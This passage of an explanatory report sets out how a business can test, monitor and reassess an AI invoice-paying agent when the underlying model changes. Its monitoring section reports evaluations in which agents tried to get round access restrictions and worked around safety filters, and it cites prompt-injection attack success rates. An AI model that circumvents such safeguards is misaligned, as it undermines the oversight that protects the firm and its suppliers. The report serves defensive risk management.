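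The trial shows that grouped tests can find such changes, but little more. The researchers generated the answers by hand in Claude's web interface, where they could not fix the exact version or settings. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day, which they attributed to a silent update. But answers to identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could also explain the failure. The researchers did not use a gate in a working application, so the trial does not estimate how many bad releases a gate would stop or how many good ones it would block.

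### How many tests are enough?

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. That is enough early in development, when changes often have large, obvious effects, but far too few to show that a failure is rare.

If a failure happens on a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the deployer needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

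**tests needed without a failure = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p***

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | What that rate means for 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 failures |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 failures |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 failures |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 failures |

Meeting the department's limit of no wrong-account payments in 3,000 invoices therefore supports a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. At this department's volume, that could still mean almost 100 such payments a year before other checks catch any. Passing 25 different tests, the number of prompts in the Claude trial, would only rule out a failure rate above about 11%.

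If one test fails, the department would need about 4,740 tests in total to make the same claim. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. The department should decide in advance whether one failure means rejection or a larger test, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the more convenient option.

The calculation assumes that the tests are separate cases drawn from the same mix as the real work. Running 30 invoices 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but these mostly show how consistent the agent is on those 30 invoices. Testing the agent on 3,000 genuine invoices also doesn't show how it treats forged ones.

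Running each test several times still helps measure consistency. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). A deployer that runs each test once could easily mistake an unreliable result for a pass. Running the old version twice on the same cases shows how much of the difference between versions is ordinary variation.

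### Running the old and new versions side by side

Sheng and Lu found no single reliable signal for negative flips, so the department has to compare the two versions case by case. People only have to check the cases where the versions give different answers, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong and don't affect which version is more accurate.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test called DISCERN. The old and new versions process the same cases, and people check only a sample of those where the answers differ. In the experiments, reaching a verdict took a median of 327 human checks, compared with 2,906 when people checked cases regardless of whether the versions agreed. If the disagreement rate is lower than the drop in accuracy the deployer would accept, no human checks are needed, because accuracy cannot have fallen by more than the disagreement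 rate.

This method needs only the models' outputs, so a customer can use it with a hosted model. In the department's earlier test of 1,000 invoices, both models were right on 873, so they could disagree on at most 127. A clerk who spends three minutes on each invoice could check those 127 in a little over six hours, instead of 50 hours for all 1,000. The experiments mostly used small models and fixed answers, and the guarantee does not cover open-ended text that a judge has to score. The method also misses errors that the two versions share, so the department still needs known answers to measure the new model's total error rate.

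A cruder measure needs no answers at all. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for comparing whole AI systems by their value and risk, define a drift statistic for two versions of an application:

**drift = requests whose type of outcome changed ÷ all requests**

For the invoice agent, the outcome types could be "pay", "refer to a clerk" and "reject". Suppose that in a run of 1,000 invoices, 30 move from "refer" to "pay" and 15 move from "pay" to "refer", so the drift is 4.5%. The department should look at the 30 first, because the new version would pay them without a clerk's review. Some changes can be improvements, so high drift alone is not grounds for rejecting the version. The statistic also misses changes within a type. If both versions pay an invoice but the new one pays ten times as much, the invoice does not count towards drift. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend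 scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and does not test the statistic on a real system.

### When a lack of evidence looks like a pass

Suppose the department tests 200 invoices. The new model corrects two of the old model's wrong amounts but gets four others wrong that the old model got right. That is a net increase of 10 errors per 1,000 invoices, twice the limit in the contract, but with only six changed cases it could easily be chance. A rule that blocks a release only after finding statistically significant harm would allow this one. A stricter rule, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, would require evidence that the increase is below 5 per 1,000, so the department would need to test more invoices.

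*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated both gates with a new model that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 groups, with 512 test cases per group. The gate that blocks a release only on proof of harm approved the model in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority gate approved it in 2.6%. Testing less makes approval more likely under the proof-of-harm gate, so a team in a hurry has an incentive to test too little.

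When Zhang and colleagues tried the stricter gate on a small set of real data, it kept the old model every time, even in an experiment where the new one was better on average. There was too little data to prove that the new model was no worse for any group. A deployer may want the stricter gate for wrong payments and a looser one for needless referrals, where adopting a worse model would waste only some of the clerks' time.

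A new model that fails its pre-adoption tests may still be suitable. When Nubank moved a card-delivery support agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, GPT-5 answered customers without first looking up their data. GPT-4.1 had done the lookup without being told to. After the bank added one instruction to use the tools first, GPT-5 had lower failure rates than GPT-4.1 on every test except conciseness, and it also did better with real customers.

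But each new prompt needs fresh test cases. If the department rewrites its prompt until the new model passes the same 1,000 invoices, the changes may not fix errors on other invoices. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, developers had 100 harmful versions to choose from and reused one set of tests for all of them. They released a harmful version 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of versions cut this to 3.0%. The simplest protection is to set some invoices aside and test on them only after the prompt is final.

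### Declared change envelopes

An upgrade is supposed to change something, so a deployer also wants to know whether the changes stayed where they belong. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to check this, which they call a declared change envelope. It has four steps:

1. Before training the update, the developer writes down which inputs it is meant to affect, for example "medical questions".
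2. The developer publishes a hash of that scope, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. Without this step, a developer could train the model first and then draw the scope around whatever had changed.
3. After training, an auditor runs the old and new models on the same traffic and compares their decisions outside the scope.
4. The update earns a certificate if the auditor can show, with a chosen confidence, that the rate of changed decisions outside the scope is below a chosen limit.

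Usama and Qadir call that rate leakage:

**leakage = out-of-scope cases where the decision changed ÷ all out-of-scope cases**

Leakage measures only whether the two models differ, so a deployer can measure it on ordinary traffic without knowing the right answers. For the same reason, an improvement outside the scope counts as leakage, and a certificate does not show that the changes inside the scope are good.

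If no decision changes in 451 out-of-scope cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that leakage is below 2%. The formula for tests without a failure requires only 149 cases for the same claim, but the extra cases allow the auditor to check the results continuously and stop at any time. Doing this with an ordinary test makes wrong certifications more likely. In a simulation, auditors who recalculated a standard confidence limit after every five cases wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was at the 2% limit, instead of the intended 5%. A more specialised test, for a limit chosen in advance, needs 172 cases and keeps the error rate under control.

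Usama and Qadir then measured how well real updates stay in scope, mainly on multiple-choice questions and with open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When an update taught a model a subject or a company rule, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. One update trained a Qwen model on medical questions, which made up 18.4% of the traffic. It changed 22.1% of the decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. In 10,000 questions, that is about 407 changes inside the scope and 808 outside. Outside the scope, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no warning.

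Another update trained the models to classify science and technology news as business. It worked, but about 90% of the decisions that changed had nothing to do with news. In the training examples, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" was always option D, and the models had partly learned to choose C over D. A firm that fine-tunes an invoice agent on examples from one supplier could likewise teach it an unintended rule.

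The researchers reduced leakage by also training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on a sample of unlabelled questions. For the news update to the Qwen model, leakage fell from 21.8% to 1.6%, and the model kept the intended change. Most updates trained this way could then be certified at a 5% limit, usually after a few hundred to a few thousand cases.

The method failed on open-ended chat. Servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can cause tiny numerical differences in a model's calculations. On multiple-choice questions, this changed under 1% of the two main models' decisions. In long answers the differences grow, and rebatching the requests to an unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of its responses. The method could not certify any update, even at a limit of 10%. The researchers used another model to judge whether the substance had changed and did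 not check its verdicts against human ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A customer of a hosted model cannot train it to copy the old version, and cannot make the provider declare a scope. A new general-purpose release may not have a narrow scope anyway. But the customer can compare the two versions' decisions on its own traffic, and write its own declaration before it sees any of the new model's output. The finance department might declare that typed invoices from existing suppliers should get the same decision as before. If those are 80% of its invoices, it receives about 320 a working day. If 1% of these decisions change, the continuous test would typically need about 2,340 cases, or a little over seven working days of invoices, to show that leakage is below 2%.

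The department should compare the decision, amount and account number, and ignore the wording of the agent's explanation. It should also check important groups separately. One update Usama and Qadir trained had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed about 90% of the answers in one small group of questions.

### Testing attacks and permissions

A new version also needs its own attack tests. The department can replay every planted instruction that has worked before and add near-target attacks, such as a request for the right payment to a slightly different account. It should run these tests on a copy of the payment system, with the permissions the agent will have in use, and check whether any money or records moved. The 3-in-*n* arithmetic applies only to attacks like those in the test, since a fraudster can invent others.

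For permissions, the most informative cases are those the agent cannot finish within the rules, such as an invoice with no purchase order.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) treats such checks as mandatory, so a high score on ordinary tasks cannot make up for a failed check. The paper recommends enforcing them with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools, and, where a violation would be unacceptable, using AI classifiers only as an aid. Abbas and colleagues similarly separate writing from the authority to act. For example, an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund while other software decides whether to issue the refund. Keeping checks outside the model also makes upgrades easier to test, because the checks stay the same when the model changes.

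The department should keep the old permissions during the upgrade. If it changes the model and raises the payment limit in the same week, it will be harder to tell which change caused a problem.

### Running the new version unseen

A deployer can test a new version on current work with a shadow run, in which the new version processes live cases but only the old version's decisions take effect. This can expose the new version to changes that old invoices don't include, such as a supplier's new layout, without letting it pay anyone. Lonkar suggests this approach for agents that can change records or trigger actions elsewhere.

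At 400 invoices a day, a shadow run takes about seven and a half working days to reach 3,000. The department pays for both models during that time, and clerks have to check the disagreements. The new version must also be unable to act on its decisions. If it shares the old version's access to the payment system, the two versions could pay every invoice twice.

A shadow run is less informative about long tasks. Suppose the new agent would email a supplier to ask about a missing order number. In a shadow run it cannot send the email, so the deployer does not learn what it would do with the reply. A shadow run also does not test how clerks respond to the new version's work, since they see only the old version's.

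### Releasing to a small share, with a way back

The next step is a canary release, which sends the new version a small share of real traffic. Nubank starts new versions on 1–5% of traffic and watches customer satisfaction, errors and the number of conversations handed to a person. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a study of prompt changes, recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours.

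Those periods suit a service with many users but are too short for the finance department. Five percent of its traffic is 20 invoices a day, or 40 in two days. If the new version made a serious mistake on 1% of invoices, there would be only a 33% chance of at least one such mistake in that time. Processing the 299 invoices needed to rule out a 1% rate would take three weeks. The small release is therefore better for finding obvious breakdowns, such as payments that the bank's software rejects, and the shadow run for finding rare errors.

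The department should write down beforehand what will stop the release and who can stop it. A single payment to an unverified account could be reason enough. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also lists unusual patterns of tool use as a trigger, which might include opening supplier records the agent never needed before. The survey recommends logging every permission check and the versions of the model, prompt and tools used in each case. Without such a log, the department might know that an invoice went wrong but not which version handled it. The department should also avoid changing the new version during the release, because results from before a prompt edit, for example, would describe a different agent.

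The department needs a working way to return to the old version. Lonkar recommends a tested recovery procedure that restores the old prompt, tools and settings along with the model. If the new version has written to the agent's memory, the department may also need to restore a copy of the memory from before the release, so that the old version doesn't read notes left by the new one.

The department can restore the old model in a minute, but that does not undo what the agent has already done outside the system. A payment to a fraudster, for example, may be impossible to recover. Holding the new version's payments for a day before they leave the bank would give the clerks time to cancel any that are wrong, but some suppliers would get their money a day later.

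The old version is also available only until the provider retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, or about 42 working days. A shadow run of eight working days and a small release of 15 would leave about 19 for building tests, fixing the prompt and keeping the old model in reserve. A department that begins after the notice arrives has little time to spare. If it begins in the last month, the old model may be retired before testing ends, and clerks would have to take over the work if the new version failed.

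### What testing costs

Anthropic claims that teams with good tests can upgrade in days while others need weeks. Anthropic benefits from quick upgrades because it sells the models, but the claim is plausible. Most of the work is in creating the first set of tests, and later upgrades can reuse many of the test cases.

Formal guarantees can require much more testing. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, testing one change on one measure takes about 84,600 observations, most of them to check whether the automatic grader is accurate. For the finance department, that would be ten months of invoices. The method is deliberately cautious, and Lonkar has tried it only in simulations.

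A firm that handles 2,000 invoices a year would not have 3,000 recent ones to test. It can still run a few dozen tests for common mistakes and known attacks, but it has no practical way to prove that an error is rare. The software check on account numbers and a low limit on automatic payments would protect the firm more than testing would, because they work whatever the model's error rate is.

### Tests that go stale

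A test can become misleading as models improve. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 solved by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The solution was better for the customer but failed the test. An invoice agent might likewise notice that a supplier had already issued a credit note, and fail a test that required full payment. But a firm may not want the clever solution, so somebody has to read the failures and decide whether to correct the test or the agent.

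Mistakes in the expected answers matter more as models get better. If the clerks' records are wrong on 1% of old invoices, a perfect model would appear to have a 1% error rate, and a model that copied the clerks' mistakes would score higher than the perfect one. A set of tests that every recent model passes can still show that a new version has become worse at something, but it cannot show which of two good versions is better, so Anthropic recommends keeping harder tests as well.

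The work also changes, and *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that a version tested on an older workload may not handle the current one. Abbas and colleagues recommend using a permanent set of tests, so that successive versions can be compared, and a fresh set that reflects recent changes. Before each upgrade, the department could keep its 1,000 old invoices and add a few hundred from the latest quarter, including every invoice in which its clerks or suppliers have found an error since the last upgrade. Attack tests need replacing most often, because fraudsters adapt.

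## What should trigger a reassessment between upgrades?

Passing the pre-adoption tests shows that a version was suitable when it went live. How long that result stays valid depends on the four factors in the loss formula, most of which can change at any time.

In the example of the unchanged agent, the expected fraud loss rose from €10,000 to €75,000 a year because forgeries improved. If the finance department reviews its risks once a year and the improvement comes at a random time, six months will pass on average before anyone notices, and the extra expected loss will be about €32,500. If the department responds within two weeks, the extra loss will be about €2,500.

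A yearly review is still necessary, because some changes happen too gradually to trigger a reassessment. If the number of invoices grows by 2% a month, exposures rise by 27% in a year without any month looking unusual. Clerks may also check a little less each week.

### Which events deserve a review?

A review can have one of three depths. Screening means reading a notice and deciding whether it affects the application, which may take ten minutes. A targeted test covers only the factor that may have changed. A full reassessment means recalculating the risk of every affected scenario and recording a new baseline risk.

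| Event | Factor most likely to move | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changed defaults or safeguards | Chance of going wrong | Targeted test of output format, refusals and tool use |
| Provider finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold | Exposures to attack; chance of going wrong if the firm uses the model and gets new filters | Screening, then a targeted test if either applies |
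| Provider publishes an incident report | Depends on the fault | Screening for the same tools, permissions or dates; targeted test if they match |
| New tools or permissions | Loss per case, and exposures to new kinds of error | Full reassessment before the change takes effect |
| A public or open-weight model gives attackers a new ability | Exposures to attack, and the chance that each attack works | Targeted attack tests and a check for missing security updates |
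| Alarm from live monitoring | Unknown at first | Investigation, with payments paused if money is at risk |

Changed defaults are easy to miss, even for specialists, so a finance department could miss one too. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that the testing firm Gray Swan had mislabelled some results in earlier cards. Gray Swan thought it had tested certain models with reasoning off, but it had missed a new default that turned reasoning on.

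When a model crosses a danger threshold, the risk of a payments agent built on it changes only indirectly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, but that finding isn't evidence of how well the model reads invoices. However, OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers, so a firm that runs its agent on Astra should find out whether the monitor can interrupt a payment halfway. A firm that uses another model should consider what attackers could do with Astra.

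When an incident is reported, the department should compare the circumstances with its own. The deletion at PocketOS is relevant to any firm whose agent can reach a token with broad permissions, whichever model the agent uses. If the report describes a fault in a hosted service, the department can search its own logs from the affected dates.

### What should a deployer watch in live use?

Providers don't announce every change, so the deployer also needs measurements of its own.

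| Measure | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|
| Refusals, and answers from a fallback model | The provider has changed a filter |
| Tool calls per invoice | The agent is failing and retrying, or opening records it did not need before |
| Blocked attempts outside its scope | The agent is overreaching, or an attacker is directing it |
| Decisions that clerks override | The agent makes more errors, or the clerks check differently |
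| Errors caught and missed | The error rate or the quality of checking has changed |
| Cost per invoice | The agent reasons for longer, retries more or runs on a different model |
| Results on fixed test invoices, run daily | The service has changed, since the invoices have not |

To set an alarm, the department needs to know how much the number of referrals normally varies. If the agent usually refers 5% of its 400 daily invoices to a clerk, it refers 20 a day on average, and if only chance is at work, the count will be between 7 and 33 on nearly every day. A count above or below that range deserves attention, because even a day with only five referrals could mean that the agent has started paying invoices it used to question. The mix of invoices changes at the end of a month, so the department should compare similar days.

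The number of errors that clerks catch can be misleading by itself. In the earlier example of an upgrade followed by laxer review, caught errors fell from 1,800 a year to 700, while missed errors rose from 200 to 300. A manager who saw only the first figure would have thought the process had improved. The department can measure the catch rate directly by adding 50 invoices with known errors to the clerks' queue, with the payments disabled. The clerks should find about 45 if they catch 90% of errors, or about 35 if they catch 70%.

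Blocked attempts can reveal a problem before it causes a loss. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing office work met a warning or an access restriction. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The log should therefore record what the agent did after each blocked attempt. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A department that reads a random 1% of its logs would probably miss behavior this rare, so a person should review every blocked attempt.

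For the daily tests, the department could run 50 old invoices whose correct treatment it knows. *AI Model Updates* (2026), advice from the research and consulting company Gartner, recommends a similar check for pricing systems, comparing the financial results for identical customer profiles from week to week. These tests are good at finding abrupt changes, but the invoice test will miss a fault that affects only Portuguese credit notes if the sample includes none.

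Gartner concedes that monitoring an agent's results catches a problem only after the agent has made its decisions. It therefore also recommends fixed limits in the billing software that freeze a transaction until an executive approves it. The finance department could cap the total that the agent pays in a day. Gartner wants one senior business executive, not the engineering team, to be accountable for the risk. That makes sense for decisions about money, but whoever is on duty should be able to stop the agent without waiting for the executive.

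### Is the service still running the same model?

A model can change without altering its answers on 50 familiar invoices. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that looks for the change itself. A deployer could use it as follows:

1. On approving a model, the deployer saves about ten answers to each of 25 prompts.
2. Later, it collects ten new answers to each prompt with the same settings.
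3. It scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the service returns only text.
4. It calculates the difference between the two sets, then shuffles the answers between them many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, it concludes that the service has changed.

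**difference = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new**

If nothing has changed, new answers resemble old ones about as much as old answers resemble each other, so the difference between the two levels of similarity is close to zero.

In simulations with ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for alterations such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. It detected a small reduction in numerical precision much less often. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

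A detected difference isn't necessarily harmful. On a coding task, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run daily, would also raise about 18 false alarms a year on a service that never changed.

Honest providers can also shift a model's answers by changing the default instructions or how the software samples words. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell these adjustments from the practice of sending some customer requests to a cheaper model. Its method relies on the fact that an adjustment tends to shift all the answers a little, whereas substitution leaves a few answers that look very unlike the advertised model's.

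Substitution is a greater worry with resellers. *KBF* (2026) notes that the price gap between the best and the cheapest models gives resellers a reason to substitute a cheaper one without telling customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers, and at one of them the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed detectably from those of the official models. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A firm that compares a service's answers only with earlier answers from the same service also cannot tell whether it was getting the advertised model to begin with.

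Frequent testing needs a cheaper method. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for model changes using log probabilities, the probabilities, on a log scale, that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly tracking would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

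A later method works with text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its response with either of two words, so that even a tiny change in the model shifts its output towards one of them. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model. The rate may be much lower for the main services that large firms use.

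Neither of these methods can identify what changed or whether the change matters to a particular customer. If one of them raises an alarm, the department should run its saved invoices. If the decisions, amounts and account numbers are all correct, it can record the alarm and carry on.

### How to read a system card for one deployment

System cards contain hundreds of numbers, most of which aren't directly relevant to any one application. In Anthropic's September card, the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 depended heavily on the test. The table shows the results with reasoning on.

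| Test | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer screen | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Using a browser | 2.09% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attack tool | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attack tool | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Gray Swan trained the stronger tool on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, and the tool made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. The invoice agent also doesn't write code or operate a screen, so none of these rates estimates its risk.

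The card can also list a result under one model when another model produced most of it. In the coding test with the earlier tool, a filter sent 95% of the answered requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The 9.26% attack success rate listed for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Comparisons between models carry over to a business's own application better than absolute rates do, if both models were given the same test with the same settings. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, with instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 8.0% of runs and Astra in 3.0%. This is a reason to expect some improvement in an office agent, but it doesn't predict the agent's error rate. The approval instructions hardly affected how often Astra disclosed data it should not have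 (4.3% without them, 4.5% with them), so a department should not rely on them to protect its suppliers' bank details.

Numbers from different cards are much harder to compare. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time in July and 4.8% in September, but the benchmark had gained scenarios and attacks in between. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 20.0% in July and OpenAI reported 27.0% in September. OpenAI says its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

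Providers also correct their cards. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because of a misconfigured test, and Anthropic changed its description of one set of Fable 5's safeguards within two days. A deployer should record the date of the card it used and check the change log before relying on a figure again.

Some questions can only go to the provider:

- Did you test the configuration that our account receives, with the same filters and default settings?
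- If a filter blocks a request, which model answers, and does the response identify it?
- Do the instructions on when to ask for approval apply to our requests, or do we have to add them?
- Did any test involve an agent that reads documents and makes payments, and what counted as a failure?
- How will you tell us about changed defaults, new safeguards and faults?

A small customer may get no answer. It then has to treat the matter as unknown and rely on its own tests and limits.

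### Three events for the invoice agent

In June, the provider releases a model that is slightly better at coding. The department uses a pinned version with no retirement date. Attackers gain little from the release because better models are already public. None of the four factors has changed. The department only needs to confirm that the provider is not redirecting the pinned name to the new release and add one line to the risk log.

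In September, the sales team asks for a higher payment limit so that large suppliers get their money sooner. The model hasn't changed, so there is no reason to retest how well it reads invoices. But if the higher limit raises the average cost of a missed error from €200 to €500, the expected loss from ordinary mistakes rises from €40,000 to €100,000 a year. To keep it at €40,000, the clerks would have to catch 96% of errors instead of 90%. The payment scenarios therefore need a full reassessment before the limit changes. The department might raise the limit only for suppliers whose accounts it has verified, and still require a clerk's approval for everyone else.

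In November, somebody publishes a tool that writes much better hidden instructions. The department has changed nothing, but its old attack results are now out of date. Suppose the share of its 600 yearly malicious invoices that fool the agent rises from 5% to 20%. If each payment is €5,000 and half get past the department's checks, the yearly fraud loss would rise from €75,000 to €300,000. If the software check on account numbers is in place and only 5% of these payments get through, the loss would be €30,000.

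The department should immediately send every invoice with a new or changed account number to a clerk. It can then run the tool against a copy of the agent, confirm that the account check still works and install any missing security updates. Retesting genuine invoices would only delay this work.

### What do companies do now?

The most independent evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which says its AI centre held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research on monitoring AI after release. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* highlights gaps in standards, data sharing and the visibility of infrastructure.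 A deployer lacks that visibility if it cannot see which software or model served its request.

The report sorts monitoring into six categories. *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, an article by the software vendor RadarFirst, lists them as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The measures for the invoice agent mostly fall under the first four.

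Workshops can show what practitioners find difficult, but not what share of companies reassess their systems between upgrades. Gartner forecasts that revenue tied to unmonitored AI will rise from $150 billion to $1 trillion by 2028, but Gartner sells advice on the problem, and its article includes no survey of what firms do.

Some indirect evidence suggests that regular monitoring is uncommon. Chauvin and Le Merrer's group concluded that outsiders leave most hosted models unmonitored because the usual methods cost too much. One public project ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company that depends on a model could easily afford that, so cost explains the lack of public monitoring better than it explains a large firm's failure to check its own agent.

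### Do releases come too often for full reviews?

Risk managers can fairly object that reassessing after every model release would leave them no time for other work. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. It had published four more by 1 September, for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, an average of one every 24 days. The shadow run and small release proposed for the invoice agent take 23 working days, or about 32 calendar days. A department that put every release through both steps would fall further behind each month, even if it followed only one provider.

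The objection is right about full reviews but not about screening. Most releases don't affect an application that stays on a pinned version. Anthropic also judged that three of the five models did not advance beyond its best existing one. For example, it wrote that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and it said something similar about Sonnet 5. Such statements help in judging whether attackers have gained a new ability, but they don't help a firm that wants to move from an older model to one of these, because that move may still be a capability jump.

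A rough calculation can show whether an event justifies more than screening:

**value of a review now = chance that it finds a problem × yearly loss it would prevent × years until the next scheduled review**

Suppose a full review takes 80 hours at €40 an hour, or €3,200, and the next one is due in six months. For the minor release, a 2% chance of preventing a loss of €50,000 a year makes an early review worth €500 over those six months, so the department should wait. For the attack tool, a 50% chance of preventing a loss of €200,000 a year makes an early review worth €50,000. The probabilities are guesses, but the two results are so far apart that better guesses would rarely change the decision.

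Firms can also save work by sorting their applications by risk. Lauren Kornutick, a Gartner analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), advises companies to build safety controls into the risk tier of each use. An agent that pays suppliers might get daily tests and a review after every relevant event, while a tool that summarises meetings might get one review a year. One person can read the release notices for all the company's applications and alert only the affected teams.

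Screening can miss a series of small changes, such as the gradual widening of an agent's permissions. The department could decide in advance to do a full reassessment after, for example, five minor changes or twelve months, whichever comes first.

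## What do laws and contracts require when a model changes?

The finance department can choose its own review schedule because none of the AI laws discussed here sets one for an agent that pays suppliers. A bank, a medical device maker or a company that ranks job applicants with AI has less freedom to do this. The comparison below covers who must reassess an application when the provider replaces the model and the deployer changes nothing else.

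| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | Who must reassess? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Most duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | The company that supplies the application under its own name |
| EU AI Act, most other business uses | Few duties | Nobody |
| EU rules on financial firms' technology (DORA) | In force since January 2025 | The financial firm, if the change is major |
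| US guidance on banks' models | Replaced in April 2026; excludes generative AI | No specific rule, but the bank has to manage the risk |
| US rules on medical devices | In force | The device maker |
| California's and New York's frontier-model laws | California's began in January 2026; New York's was due to begin in January 2027 | The provider, for catastrophic risks only |

### What the EU requires model providers to disclose

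Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer can be a builder, a user, or both. A builder, which the Act calls a "provider", develops an application and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A user runs the application, and the Act uses the term "deployer" only for this role. The manufacturer is both if it built its own invoice agent, but only a user if it bought the agent from a software company.

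Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required companies that train general-purpose models to give builders up-to-date documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The documentation must cover matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, and input and output formats. But the article sets no notice period for changes, and it doesn't require companies to test a new version on any customer's work.

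The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, goes a little further. Signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to answer a builder's reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years. A builder that wants to know which filters or defaults a provider tested can cite the Code if it needs the answer to understand the model or comply with the Act.

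### High-risk uses and the postponement

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as machinery. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, but a tool that the manufacturer's personnel department might use to rank job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

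In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The personnel department has about a year to prepare.

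Once the duties begin, users will have to follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report risks and incidents. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a summary on the Commission's information site, adds that employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Users must also keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a model change. If the model changed in January and a rejected applicant complained in September, the employer might already have deleted all logs from before the change.

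*Article 26*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires users to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention model changes, users have no specific duty to check for any. But users who have reason to think the system has become a risk to people's health, safety or rights must tell the builder and the authorities, and stop using it.

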